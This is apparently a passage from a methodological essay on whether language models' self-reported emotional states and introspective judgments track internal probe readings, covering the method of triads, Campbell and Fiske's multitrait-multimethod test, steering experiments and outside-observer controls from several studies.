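One of their settings explains this result. All four tests had a sensitivity and specificity of .9, so unrelated tests agreed on 82% of patients, while the two related tests agreed on 87%. The fitted model came close to the higher figure, predicting 86%, by overestimating the accuracy of the related tests and underestimating the specificity of the other two. It therefore predicted that the other two would agree on only 79% of patients, which made their actual agreement of 82% look suspiciously high. The check worked as intended when the unrelated tests were much more accurate than the related ones,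 but researchers without labels usually can't know whether this is the case.

An accurate signal can appear inaccurate when most of the other signals make related errors. *An Iterative, Frequentist Approach for Latent Class Analysis* (Schoneberg, Kreienbrock and Campe, 2021) simulated 10,000 animals, 3% of which had a disease. One test detected 90% of the cases. The other two detected 70% and 65%, and their errors were strongly related. When the analysis assumed that the tests were independent, it estimated the best test's sensitivity at 13%. When dependence terms were added, correct and incorrect solutions fit the data equally well, so the result depended on the starting values.

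Gorbett and colleagues used the Dawid–Skene method to estimate each language model's error rate, then took the lower rate in each pair as the maximum rate of false agreement. On film reviews, the actual rate exceeded this estimated maximum for 51 of 78 pairs of outputs. The method can underestimate error rates because it counts agreement as evidence that a claim is true, even when most models accept the same false claim.

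### Adding a third signal

Ratings and probe scores don't have to become yes-or-no answers before researchers can use a third signal. Suppose a stated signal S, an internal signal I and another signal X all follow the target T, and their errors are unrelated. The correlation between any two of them is then the product of their correlations with the target. For example, r(S, I) = r(S, T) × r(I, T). Combining the three correlations cancels everything except the link between S and the target:

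r(S, T)² = r(S, I) × r(S, X) / r(I, X)

Researchers can estimate the share of variation that comes from the target for any of the three signals. They multiply the signal's correlations with the other two signals, then divide by the correlation between those two. If the assumption holds, this share equals the signal's reliability.

Nutrition researchers call this the *method of triads* (Bennett, Landry and colleagues, 2017, *Systematic review of statistical approaches to quantify, or correct for, measurement error*). Researchers typically compare a questionnaire about usual diet, a person's recollection of what they ate in the past 24 hours, and a marker in blood or urine. *Relative Validity and Reproducibility of a Semi-quantitative Food Frequency Questionnaire* (2025) gives an example for folate. The questionnaire correlated at .49 with the recollections and .45 with the blood marker, and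 the recollections and the marker correlated at .48. The formula gives .49 × .45 / .48 = .46 for the questionnaire, and the square root of that, .68, is its estimated correlation with true intake.

Two self-reports of diet from the same person can share errors, since someone who forgets snacks may leave them out of both. Bennett and colleagues note that this often violates the method's main assumption. A stated signal and an internal signal from one language model could also share errors.

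Suppose S and I correlate at .80, and each correlates at .30 with X:

| Signal | Calculation | Result | Possible true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| S | .80 × .30 / .30 | .80 | .20 |
| I | .80 × .30 / .30 | .80 | .20 |
| X | .30 × .30 / .80 | .11 | .45 |

The true values in the last column produce the same correlations if S and I, like the earlier pair of signals, correlate at .80 mostly through shared error. The target accounts for only 20% of the variation in S and in I, and 45% in X, so S and I each correlate with X at √(.20 × .45), or .30. X is the best of the three signals, but the formula makes it look by far the worst. A researcher who trusted the result would discard X and keep the two signals that share an error.

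The researcher couldn't tell from these results that an assumption had failed, because all three values are possible. But a failed assumption sometimes produces an impossible value. *Validation of a Semi-Quantitative Food-Frequency Questionnaire for Dutch Pregnant Women* (2020) reports an estimated correlation of 1.10 between stated and true vitamin B12 intake, which the researchers reduced to 1. Random variation in a small sample can also produce an impossible value, so such a value doesn't show which assumption failed.

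The formula is safer for setting limits. If the errors in X are unrelated to those in S and I, S must correlate with the target at least as strongly as it correlates with X. That gives a lower limit of .30 in the example. The method of triads gives an upper limit of √.80, or .89, because error shared by S and I raises the estimate. The true correlation, √.20 or .45, lies between them. Some nutrition researchers report such limits. For folate, they were .45 and .68 in the first study and .24 and .86 in the Dutch one, so the range can be too wide to be very useful.

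A second outside signal would help more. Suppose Y is as good as X, and its errors are unrelated to those of the other three signals. S correlates at .30 with both X and Y, and X and Y correlate at .45. Applying the formula to S, X and Y gives .30 × .30 / .45, or .20, which is correct. The calculation no longer uses the misleading correlation between S and I. The hard part is finding two outside signals whose errors are independent of the model's errors and of each other.

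### When the reference shares the error

An outside reference may share some errors with the signals it is meant to check. For example, a popular misconception could lead human graders and language models to the same wrong answer. *A Closed-Form Estimator and Diagnostic Battery for Anchor–Judge Error Correlation* (Sunkavalli, 2026) proposes a way to estimate how strongly a reference's errors correlate with the error that several language-model judges share. The method requires at least two judges and two references, but neither reference has to be free of the shared error.

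The judges' scores follow the earlier equations for S and I. The references X and Y contain the target, noise and an unknown amount of the shared error. The variance of the target is then:

var(T) = (K × P − M₁ × M₂) / (K + P − M₁ − M₂)

K is the covariance between the two judges, and P is the covariance between the two references. M₁ and M₂ are the covariances of the judges' average score with X and with Y.

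Suppose the target has a variance of .2 and the shared error a variance of .6, and that X contains half of the shared error and Y a quarter of it. The covariances are then K = .80, P = .275, M₁ = .50 and M₂ = .35, and the formula gives .045 / .225, or .20, which is correct. If researchers wrongly assumed that X and Y were free of the shared error, the method of triads would give .50 × .35 / .275, or .64. They would conclude that the target accounts for 64% of the variation in each judge's scores, when it accounts for 20%.

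This result depends on all the shared error coming from a single source. Suppose a misconception also affects both judges and both references equally, with a variance of .1. Each of the four covariances rises by .1, and the formula gives .30 instead of .20 because it includes the misconception as part of the target. Sunkavalli acknowledges that no test based on these covariances can detect such an error, because the error affects the scores exactly as the target does.

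Some other violations can be detected. The model assumes that every judge responds equally to the target and to the shared error, so with three or more judges, every pair should have the same covariance. Sunkavalli tested this on three people who had rated 431 stories and on six language models that had scored 499 answers, and both panels failed the test.

The six-model panel also shows how wrong the estimates can be when a panel fails the test. Sunkavalli constructed three references whose errors had known correlations of 0, .4 and .7 with the judges' shared error. The estimates were .89, .96 and 1.03, so even the uncorrelated reference looked heavily contaminated. No real panel has yet passed the test, so the evidence for the method comes mainly from simulations.

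Researchers can't run the test with only a stated signal and an internal signal as judges, because two judges have a single covariance and there is no other to compare it with. A third signal from the same model would make the test possible, but the wording of the prompt might cause an error shared by all three, which the test can't detect if it affects them equally.

If the judges and references all give ratings in a few ordered categories, such as 1 to 7, no number of references is enough to determine how much error they share. Sunkavalli gives an example in which the same observed correlations fit a contamination of either .30 or .80. At least three references on a continuous scale make estimation possible, but the results are much less precise than if the judges' scores were continuous too.

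## Does a rating track the state it names, and does asking change it?

A model's happiness rating could agree with its happiness probe just because both rise in any pleasant conversation. The rating would then agree about equally well with a probe for interest or focus, and researchers would learn little from it about happiness in particular. They can check for this by measuring several states at once, each in more than one way.

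### Campbell and Fiske's test

The psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed this check in 1959, in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*. Researchers measure several traits by several methods, then correlate every measure with every other. This invented example has two states, each measured by a rating and a probe:

| | Happiness rating | Interest rating | Happiness probe |
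|---|---|---|---|
| Interest rating | .60 | | |
| Happiness probe | .40 | .35 | |
| Interest probe | .30 | .45 | .20 |

Campbell and Fiske had four requirements:

1. Two measures of the same trait should clearly correlate. Here the correlations are .40 for happiness and .45 for interest.
2. Those correlations should be higher than the ones between measures that share neither trait nor method. The example passes narrowly, since those are .30 and .35.
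3. They should also be higher than the correlations between different traits measured by the same method. The example fails, because the two ratings correlate at .60.
4. The traits should relate to one another in the same pattern under every method. Checking this takes at least three traits.

The failure suggests that something besides the named states affects both ratings, such as a tendency to give high numbers in friendly conversations. That tendency would be part of e₁, the error in the stated signal alone.

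The second requirement can expose some shared error, C. If friendliness raised every rating and every probe score, measures of different states would correlate almost as strongly as measures of the same state. But states such as happiness and interest may occur together, so some correlation between them doesn't necessarily indicate shared error. The requirement also can't detect an error that is specific to one state. If cheerful wording raised the happiness rating and the happiness probe score but didn't affect the measures of interest, the two happiness measures could meet every requirement.

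### Eight models and four states

Martorell and Bianchi measured happiness, interest, focus and impulsivity in eight models with 1 to 27 billion parameters, from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. Each model held 100 conversations of ten turns. The researchers wrote 40 of the topics to bring out one end of a state, such as boredom. After each response, they replayed the conversation up to that point, added a question about the state and recorded the model's rating from 0 to 9. They kept the question out of the original conversation so it couldn't affect later turns. This gave 1,000 ratings for each of the 32 combinations of model and state.

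They built all four probes the same way as the happiness probe, from answers the model wrote under opposite instructions. The first version of the paper prints these instructions. The happiness instruction calls for a warm, optimistic tone and includes the line, "You are not just pretending to be happy, you are not acting." The boredom instruction calls for minimal responses and little curiosity.

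This procedure gives a direction for every layer. The researchers chose the layer that best separated 20 short first-person statements at one end of the state from 20 at the other. They excluded the first and last fifths of the layers to lower the chance of choosing one that mainly captured style. The probe score is an average over the chosen layer and the two layers on each side.

In Llama 3.2 3B, the average probe scores of the opposing statements were 1.7 to 3.6 standard deviations apart. This somewhat overstates how well the probes separate them, because the same statements were used to choose the layer. Still, the tested model didn't write the statements, so the probes can detect happy or bored language beyond the answers used to build them.

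### Before and after the question

The probe explained 2.0% of the rating's variance within conversations when the researchers read it during the response before the question, and 13.6% when they read it after the question, as the model began its answer. Both figures cover only the combinations with a positive and significant association, which inflates them. Over all 32 combinations, the averages were 1.0% and 8.4%.

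When the happiness probe scored one standard deviation higher during the earlier response, the happiness rating was about .10 standard deviations higher on average. For the other three states, the average difference was .03 standard deviations. Noise may weaken the measured relationship, but it would have to be severe to make a strong relationship look this weak. If both signals had a reliability of .50, Spearman's correction would raise a correlation of .10 to only .20.

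The timing also puts the model at a slight disadvantage, because the question is about how it feels "right now" while the probe reading comes from its previous response. Martorell and Bianchi therefore also asked how the model had felt while writing that response. This raised the association by .03 to .05 for three of the states, but the association never exceeded .11.

Asking the question had a large effect on the probe scores. The researchers compared the score after the question with the score in the next turn when the conversation continued without the question. The median difference was 3.1 standard deviations. If ordinary scores follow a normal distribution, a shift of that size moves the average score beyond 99.9% of them.

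The shift depended little on what the question was about. Asking the model to rate its response's length or formality, or asking about the user, moved the probe scores about as much. On average, all six questions moved the scores towards sadness, boredom, distraction and impulsiveness. The interest score shifted most, by about five standard deviations. The format may partly explain this, because the questions required a bare number and the instructions used for the "bored" end of the probe had called for minimal responses.

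A large shift doesn't by itself weaken the relationship between a rating and the earlier state. If the question lowered every score by exactly 3.1 standard deviations, the scores would stay in the same order, and the earlier reading would predict the rating as well as the later one. The earlier reading predicted the rating only weakly, which means that the order changed too.

The state after the question also seems to be temporary. The score at the start of one response had a median correlation of about .50 with the score at the start of the next, but the score after the happiness question or its counterparts had a median correlation of only about .12 with the score at the start of the next response. So a reading taken after the question is a poor guide to the model's state when the conversation continues.

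But some of the earlier state remains after the question. The correlation between the rating and the later probe reading rose from .14 in the first turn to .30 in turns 7 to 10. If the question had completely replaced the earlier state, the correlation should not have changed with the length of the conversation.

### What each reading may contain

The higher figure measured after the question may overstate how well the rating tracks the state. By then, the model is about to write a digit, and its activations must contain information about which one. If the direction for happiness partly represents large numbers, the probe score would partly duplicate the rating.

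The control question about length doesn't rule this out. The happiness probe's association with the happiness rating was .33 after the happiness question and only .07 after the length question. But after the length question, the model was preparing a number for length, and the probe could have been picking up that number instead. Reversing the scale would be a better check. If 0 meant very happy, a good happiness probe should score high when the model is about to write a low digit, while a probe that responds to large numbers should score low.

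The reading taken before the question has a different problem. Martorell and Bianchi concede that the probes may measure only expressed affect, and the happiness probe is based on instructions to show happiness "mostly in phrasing and cadence". A weak association between this reading and the model's rating would then mean that the rating hardly depends on the tone of the model's last response, which isn't necessarily a fault. Someone who feels miserable can write a cheerful email, and an honest rating of their mood would not match the email's tone.

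The study therefore gives good evidence that the rating and the earlier probe reading measure different things. It can't show which is closer to the model's real state, or whether the model has such a state.

### The right probe is often not the best match

Martorell and Bianchi report enough to apply all four of Campbell and Fiske's requirements, though they don't present their results as a test of them. The first requirement is a clear correlation between the two measures of one state. Even after the question was asked, the association was positive and significant in only 19 of the 32 combinations.

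For the second requirement, the researchers compared each rating with all four probes, read after the question. The rating was most strongly associated with its own probe in 9 of the 32 cases, while picking a probe at random would give 8 on average. In Llama 3.2 3B, the focus rating's association was .67 with the happiness probe and .43 with the interest probe, but only .03 with the focus probe.

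A finer comparison is slightly more favorable. On average, a rating's association with its own probe was .08 weaker than its association with the strongest of the other three. Some shortfall is normal, because the best of three probes has an advantage over any single one. When the researchers shuffled which probe belonged to which state, the average shortfall was .15, significantly larger than .08 (p = .013). So the ratings match their own probes slightly better than chance, but far too weakly to treat a focus rating as a measure of focus.

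Some probes are similar, so a rating might match the wrong probe because it is nearly the same as the right one. This similarity explains only a small part of the result. The angle between the probes' directions accounted for 3% of the variation in the ratings' associations with other probes, and the correlation between the probes' scores accounted for 11%.

The third and fourth requirements concern the correlations between different states. These are the averages over the eight models:

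| Pair of states | Ratings | Probes before the question | Probes after the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happiness and interest | .34 | .52 | .28 |
| Happiness and focus | .42 | −.05 | .16 |
| Interest and focus | .44 | −.02 | .24 |
| Happiness and impulsivity | .10 | −.25 | −.26 |
| Interest and impulsivity | .11 | −.53 | −.17 |
| Focus and impulsivity | −.03 | −.27 | −.14 |

The focus rating correlates at .42 and .44 with the ratings of happiness and interest, but its association with its own probe averages only .09 after the question, so it fails the third requirement badly. Ratings and probes also differ in how they relate one state to another. Models that rate themselves as more interested tend to rate themselves as slightly more impulsive, but their probe scores for those two states are negatively correlated.

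A general tendency to give higher or lower numbers would explain much of this, because it would raise the correlations among the ratings without affecting probe readings taken before the question. The tendency might also be a reaction to how well the conversation is going. That could be useful to know, but a single question about the conversation would measure it equally well.

### Ratings of the user

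If a self-report comes from the model's own state, it should change when the question is about someone else. Martorell and Bianchi asked the models to rate the assistant in the third person and, separately, to rate the user. They then measured how closely each of these ratings followed the self-report:

| State | Rating of the assistant | Rating of the user |
|---|---|---|
| Happiness | .39 | .27 |
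| Interest | .44 | .37 |
| Focus | .31 | .38 |
| Impulsivity | .31 | .27 |

The self-report was only slightly closer to the rating of the assistant than to the rating of the user, and for focus it was closer to the rating of the user. Some similarity between the self-report and the user's rating is reasonable, because a dull conversation can bore both sides. But the third-person question about the assistant concerns the same state as the self-report, so its answers should have matched the self-report much more closely than answers about the user did. An association of .31 to .44 between two questions about the same assistant is low, and suggests that small changes in wording matter about as much as whom the question is about.

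### When steering affects the rating

The ratings respond to the model's activations. When the researchers steered along a probe's direction throughout the replay, going from the negative end to the positive raised the happiness rating by an average of 2.1 points and the other ratings by about one point. The first version of the paper treated a similar result as evidence of introspection, because changing the internal state had changed the report.

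The current version adds a test of when the steering matters. The researchers steered Llama 3.2 3B during only part of the replay and measured the change in the rating, in points:

| State | Whole replay | Before the question only | From the question on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happiness | .46 | −.01 | .47 |
| Interest | .65 | .02 | .64 |
| Focus | 2.75 | .81 | 1.86 |
| Impulsivity | 1.54 | .04 | 1.36 |

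Steering only during the preceding response moved the probe score there by 9 to 16 times its usual standard deviation but changed the rating by at most 0.05 points. Nearly all the change in the rating came from steering while the model processed the question and began its answer, except for focus, where steering earlier parts of the conversation had some effect. This fits the correlations, which were much stronger after the question. The rating appears to depend on activations that form while the model is answering, and hardly at all on the earlier ones it is supposed to describe.

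Some of the effect may not be specific to the state. Any large disturbance could change a rating, so the researchers also steered two models along 20 random directions of the same size. In Llama 3.2 3B, steering along the probe's direction moved the ratings for interest, focus and impulsivity further than any random direction did, but 7 of the random directions moved the happiness rating further than the probe's did. In the 1-billion-parameter Llama, the probe's direction had a larger effect than all 20 only for happiness.

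### Larger models

The average association with the earlier state did not change significantly with model size in either the Llama or the Gemma family. When measured after the question, the association grew with size in Llama, by .06 for each doubling of the parameters, but stayed flat in Gemma. Larger models were no better at matching each rating to its own probe, and in Gemma they were slightly worse.

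Other results improved with model size. In larger models, asking the question changed the probe readings less, the four ratings were less alike, and the self-report was more clearly distinct from the rating of the user. These trends come from three Llama models and four Gemma models, the largest of which is far smaller than the leading commercial models. It isn't safe to assume that the commercial models fail in the same way, or that their size prevents these failures.

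### A less favorable second look

The first version of the paper, from March 2026, reached a much more optimistic conclusion. In Llama 3.2 3B, it reported correlations of .76 for interest, .68 for happiness, .51 for impulsivity and .40 for focus. It argued that self-reports could help validate probes: "When probe and self-report agree, confidence in both increases". The current version, from October, warns against treating the ratings as a reliable measure.

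| | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Mainly Llama 3.2 3B, with further tests on four others | Eight |
| Conversations per model | 40, on everyday topics | 100, including topics written to bring out a state |
| Probe reading | Response before the question | The same, plus readings after the question and at other points |
| Main score | Spearman's rho over 400 pooled turns | Slope from a mixed model, adjusted for turn number |
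| Main comparison | Random directions | Other states' probes and other questions |

In the March version, the trained probes correlated with the ratings more strongly than random directions did. This shows that the probes carry relevant information, but the test is easy to pass because a happiness probe could beat a random direction by detecting any pleasant conversation. The October version's comparison with the other three probes is a much harder test, and it is the one Campbell and Fiske's second requirement calls for.

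The March version also reported how much of the rating's variance a curve of any shape could explain, as long as it never fell. This score was .12 for focus, but such a flexible curve also fits some of the noise. Random directions scored .03 to .11, so the score for focus was barely above what random directions reached.

The choice of statistics probably contributed to the difference between the versions. Drift over the conversation may have raised the pooled correlations, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the March version also compared the 40 conversations at their first turn and found correlations of .26 to .65. A similar comparison in the October version found an average correlation of .13 across all models and states.

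The next table shows both versions' results. The March column gives pooled rank correlations and the other two give slopes in standard deviations, so the March figures are only roughly comparable with the rest.

| Model and state | March, before the question | October, before the question | October, after the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B, happiness | .68 | .06 | .57 |
| Llama 3B, interest | .76 | .02 | .59 |
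| Llama 3B, focus | .40 | .01 | .03 |
| Llama 3B, impulsivity | .51 | .02 | .45 |
| Llama 8B, happiness | .93 | .07 | .10 |
| Llama 8B, interest | .96 | .11 | .88 |

Both versions describe the earlier reading as coming from the response before the question, so a change of position doesn't explain the drop. But four of the six March figures are much closer to the October readings after the question than to those before it. The October version doesn't discuss the earlier results, and the cause of the difference is unclear. Its larger sample and harder comparisons are good reasons to prefer its conclusion, but a replication by another team would be valuable.

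The March version also made its claim about model size look stronger by leaving out two combinations of model and state where steering had moved the rating the wrong way. Without them, the average share of variance explained rose from .12 in the 1-billion-parameter model to .61 in the 8-billion one. With all four states included, it rose from about .09 to about .46. Leaving out a probe that fails a steering check is defensible, but the check uses the model's rating, so a good probe could fail because the model reports the state badly. Removing such cases makes self-reports look more accurate than they are.

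In another March experiment, steering Llama 3.2 3B along the focus direction raised the share of variance explained for happiness from .30 at one extreme of steering to .76 at the other. The happiness ratings and probe scores also became more varied, gaining .81 and .58 bits of entropy respectively. The steering may therefore have raised the correlation just by widening the range of both signals, without making either a more accurate measure of the model's state.

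### Anthropic's welfare interviews

To assess the welfare of Claude Mythos Preview, released to a limited group in April 2026, Anthropic examined the model's self-reported attitudes, its behavior and its internal representations of emotion concepts. The company wrote that, across these methods, the model appeared to be "the most psychologically settled model we have trained". Agreement between the methods is encouraging, but training a model to write calmly could make it look settled on all three.

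In the June card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the strongest of Anthropic's 57 correlations between ratings and emotion probes were .3 to .4 in magnitude. According to Martorell and Bianchi, Anthropic read those probes only after the question. The best comparison is therefore their correlation for happiness after the question, .33, not the .10 before it. Anthropic's correlations don't show whether the ratings track anything in the model during its ordinary work. The strongest ones are also likely to be somewhat lower on new questions, because chance partly determines which correlations are strongest.

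The way an interviewer opens an interview can also change the probe readings a lot. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos*, describes Anthropic's finding that Mythos 5's probes indicated more joy and tranquility, and less sadness and fear, when the question began with a greeting from the company's model welfare team. In Martorell and Bianchi's study, rating questions had moved the happiness probe towards sadness. This doesn't conflict with Anthropic's finding, because their study compared asking with not asking, while Anthropic compared two ways of asking.

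The greeting might change the model's state, or the probes might just respond to friendly words. An equally friendly greeting from a team that studies something else, such as software bugs, would help separate these explanations. If the probes shifted by the same amount, the mention of welfare would not be the cause.

Opus 5's ratings often come with a warning not to trust them, as Mythos 5.1's do. Mowshowitz notes in *Claude Opus 5* that the model's answers described its own reports as unreliable 97% of the time and included the caveat about its training 74% of the time. The warning may be correct, but it appears in nearly every answer, so it doesn't help anyone tell the better reports from the worse ones.

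Comparing models is not very informative either, because their ratings differ too little to show much about whether models that rate themselves higher also score as happier on probes. Anthropic describes both Opus 5's and Mythos 5.1's views of their circumstances as mildly positive, and Mythos 5.1's self-rated sentiment is in line with that of other recent models.

Most of Campbell and Fiske's test can't be applied to a single sentiment rating, because the rating measures only one trait by self-report. If Anthropic asked for separate ratings of joy, fear and boredom, it could check whether each rating correlates most strongly with the probe for the same state. It could also read the same probes while the model is still working, before any interview begins, to check whether the ratings describe a state that existed before the question.

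## Comparing the model with an outside observer

Anyone who reads a friendly conversation can guess that the model will rate itself happy, and perhaps that a happiness probe will score high too. If an outsider's guesses match the probe as well as the model's own ratings do, the agreement between rating and probe can be explained without self-knowledge. The outsider can be a person, another language model, or a simple predictor that sees only the text the model received.

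### Observers who guessed like the subjects

This control comes from research on people. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people often explain their own behavior just by judging what would plausibly have caused it. In one study, 81 students memorized word pairs such as "ocean–moon" and later had to name an example of a category such as detergents. The pairs doubled the share of students who gave the related answer, such as Tide, from 10% to 20%. When asked to explain their answers, the students almost never mentioned the pairs. They said that Tide was the best-known brand, or that their mother used it.

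Nisbett and Wilson also described the study to observers, who estimated which pairs would affect which answers. The observers' estimates correlated positively with the students' own reports, but both correlated slightly negatively with the real effects. The two groups' similar accuracy shows little, because when subjects do no better than guessing, observers can hardly do worse. Their similar mistakes are more informative, since they suggest that both groups relied on the same assumptions.

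A second experiment, by Nisbett and Bellows, avoids a floor effect for one of its four judgments. Women read a long job application in which the researchers varied five facts, such as whether the applicant had excellent grades or had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. The women then judged the applicant and reported how each fact had influenced them. Observers, who never saw the application, guessed the influence of each fact from a one-line description.

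| Judgment | Correlation of subjects' reports with observers' guesses | Correlation of subjects' reports with real effects |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | .99 | .94 |
| Liking | .89 | −.31 |
| Sympathy | .84 | .14 |
| Flexibility | .77 | .11 |

For intelligence, the subjects' reports were almost perfect, but the observers' guesses were just as good, correlating at .98 with the real effects. The observers could rely on the common knowledge that good grades make a person seem intelligent. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that even a very accurate report is evidence of awareness only if it is more accurate than an observer's.

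Each of these correlations covers only five facts, so a value of .14 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −.85 to .91. The researchers also averaged the reports over subjects, so the correlations would not show whether an individual woman knew that the coffee had put her off more than it would most people.

### Own agreement minus outside agreement

For a language model, the score is a difference:

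self-advantage = agreement(S, I) − agreement(O, I)

S is the model's stated signal, I is its internal signal, and O is an outside observer's prediction of I. Researchers can use any score to measure how well S and O each agree with I, as long as they use the same score for both. They don't need ground truth because they compare both S and O with the internal signal.

The size of the self-advantage depends on how good the observer is. Suppose S and I each have a variance of 1, of which .2 is independent noise. The remaining .8 might come entirely from cues in the question that anyone can see, or .2 of it might be private to the model. The table gives the correlations for an observer who uses all the visible cues.

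| | Visible cues only | Partly private |
|---|---|---|
| Own agreement | .80 | .80 |
| Outside agreement, observer as noisy as the report | .80 | .67 |
| Self-advantage | 0 | .13 |
| Outside agreement, noise-free observer | .89 | .77 |
| Self-advantage | −.09 | .03 |

A very precise observer can nearly hide a model's private information, because noise in the model's report lowers the model's agreement. A careless observer can give a model a self-advantage even when the model has no private information. It therefore helps to compare the model with several observers and report each one's agreement separately.

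Subtracting outside agreement cancels the effect of any error that both of the model's signals share with the observer. For example, if a familiar name raises both signals, it will probably raise the observer's prediction too. When the observer is another language model, the subtraction also cancels the effect of falsehoods that both models have learned.

Comparing the model with an outside observer does not remove errors peculiar to that model. Suppose only one model has learned, wrongly, that Sydney is the capital of Australia. Its stated and internal confidence will both be high, while an outsider will expect them to be lower. The self-advantage will therefore be positive even though both signals are wrong. A positive score is evidence of *privileged access*, meaning information about the model that outsiders lack, but not of accuracy. A report with a score of zero can still be useful,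 because cues that outsiders can see may help users.

The observer also needs limits, because anyone with a copy of the model could run it and read the internal signal directly. Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, propose that a model introspects only if its method is more reliable than any that a third party could use with the same amount of computation or less. They applied this test to the temperature setting that Comșa and Shanahan had asked Gemini about. Four models wrote a factual, neutral or "crazy" sentence and judged whether their temperature was high or low. They nearly always answered "high" after a crazy sentence and "low" after a factual one. Their accuracy was no better than chance or than that of other models shown the same sentence.

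### Predictors that see only the input

A simple predictor can be a surprisingly strong observer. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) re-examined two studies in which models learned from examples to predict labels that researchers had computed from the models' own activations. Success seemed to require access to those activations.

One study gave models a claim that contradicted a fact they had learned, such as that the capital of France is Rome. The researchers measured how strongly the models' activations favored the true answer and the false one, and sorted each strength into one of three levels for the model to predict. Singh and colleagues trained a linear predictor on only the embeddings of two words, such as "France" and "Rome". Embeddings are the fixed lists of numbers that a model looks up before it processes any text.

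| Accuracy in predicting the level | Model itself | Predictor that sees two words |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B, true answer | .46 | .50 |
| Llama 3 70B, false answer | .54 | .55 |
| Gemma 3 27B, true answer | .48 | .57 |
| Gemma 3 27B, false answer | .42 | .50 |

The predictor had an advantage because it could learn from up to 450 examples, while the models saw 30. But in the other study, which used descriptions of ethical and unethical acts, a predictor given as many examples as the model also matched or beat it. Singh and colleagues then replaced the labels in that study with arbitrary ones that were still computed from the activations but no longer followed the meaning of the text. The models' accuracy fell almost to what they would get by always giving the more common label. The models seem to have been classifying the text. The prompt alone may also explain some reports of altered activations.

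Researchers can also control for cues they have identified. In *Metacognition and Self-Modeling in LLMs*, models chose whether to answer a question or pass it to a teammate. The correlation between this choice and whether the model could answer correctly was at most .32, and some of it might have come from surface features such as the question's length. After adjustment for several such features, the link was still significant on all four question sets for five models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. The paper acknowledges that unidentified cues could explain the remaining link. A trained predictor is a stricter control because it can use cues that researchers haven't identified.

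### Models that predict themselves best

The best-known positive result comes from Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*. They asked models to predict a property of their own answer to a prompt, such as its second character or whether it would be an even number, without first writing the answer or any reasoning. They then checked each prediction by running the model on the prompt.

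Before fine-tuning, the models did about as well as always guessing the most common answer. The researchers then fine-tuned each model on 30,000 examples of its own behavior. They also trained other models on the same number of examples of that model's behavior, and tested all the models on six new datasets.

| Behavior to predict | Own accuracy | Other model's accuracy | Self-advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
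| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) | 16.7 points |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 3.1 70B) | 12.8 points |

GPT-4o was the stronger model overall, but it was worse than Llama at predicting Llama. Each model predicted itself better than the other model did, which general ability can't explain. More training didn't close the gap either, as GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama stopped improving after about 10,000 examples, at 35.2%.

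In a further test, Binder and colleagues changed the self-trained GPT-4o's behavior by fine-tuning it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They gave it no examples of predictions about its new behavior. Where its behavior had changed, its predictions matched the new behavior 35.4% of the time and the old behavior 21.7% of the time, so they weren't based only on what it had learned about its old behavior.

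The advantage has limits. GPT-3.5's self-advantage was only 0.8 points. Models couldn't predict features of long outputs, such as the main character's name in a story they would write. In predicting whether hints or a challenge such as "Are you sure?" would sway Llama, GPT-4o was 76.5% accurate and Llama itself was 74.5% accurate.

Binder and colleagues suggest that the models simulate themselves. To predict the second character of its answer, a model would begin to compute the answer as usual and then pick out the character. That would also explain the failures on long outputs, which don't fit into a single pass through the network. Singh and colleagues accept that self-simulation involves privileged access, but point out that it doesn't require the model to represent its own internal states. Self-simulation would also reproduce the model's mistakes. If a model would wrongly answer "Sydney",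 its simulation will too.

### Judgments that fit other models just as well

In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) found no self-advantage. They tested 21 open models, with 1.5 to 405 billion parameters, on pairs of sentences in which only one was grammatical. The internal signal was the difference between the log probabilities a model gave the two sentences. The stated signal was how strongly the model favored one sentence when asked, for example, which was better English.

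The researchers correlated each model's stated preferences with its own probabilities and with those of every other model, including some that differed from it only in the random numbers used to start training. They kept only the 294 of 1,048 pairs on which at least 5% of the models disagreed, to leave room for a model's own probabilities to match its stated preferences better than another model's did.

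No correlation was higher than .25, even when the judgments and probabilities came from the same model. A model's judgments correlated with its own probabilities no more strongly than with those of nearly identical models or other models from its family. The correlation with unrelated models' probabilities was weaker, but only by about .03. After adjusting for how similar two models' probabilities were, the researchers found no added correlation when the judgments and probabilities came from the same model. A second experiment, on which of two words better continued a text, had the same result.

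The low correlations are another floor problem, because if a model's reports barely correlate with its own probabilities, they can't correlate with them much better than an outsider's reports do. The models understood the task, since they picked the grammatical sentence well above chance by either method. They seem to have used different information to judge a sentence than to assign it a probability.

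### How both results can hold

One difference between the two studies is that Binder and colleagues trained their models to predict themselves, while Song, Mahowald and Hu tested models without such training. Binder's models also did poorly before training, so the results agree for models that lack this training.

The tasks also differ in how directly a model can do them. It can find the second character of its answer by starting to produce the answer, but to compare the total probabilities of two sentences, it would have to combine the probabilities of all their tokens.

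The most important difference for anyone using this control is the choice of observer. Llama and GPT-4o come from different companies and complete sentences in different ways. Song, Mahowald and Hu argue that a model might predict its own behavior better than an unrelated model does simply because it is more similar to itself. Binder's observers were trained on thousands of examples of the other model's behavior, which weakens this objection but doesn't remove it. A good test would train a model nearly identical to the target on the target's behavior. If that model predicted the target as well as the target predicted itself, similarity would be enough to explain the advantage.

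The same objection applies to a newer positive result. *Me, Myself, and π* (Naphade, Bhargav et al., 2026) reports that, on average, models predicted their own outputs better than other models predicted them (p = .021), without special training. One task was to name a particular word of a reply, such as the fifth, before writing it. The other models had no training on the target's behavior, and the comparison doesn't adjust for similarity, so these observers were weaker than Binder's.

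I think the evidence supports only a modest claim, that training can probably give a model some usable access to what it is about to output.

### When models succeed and fail together

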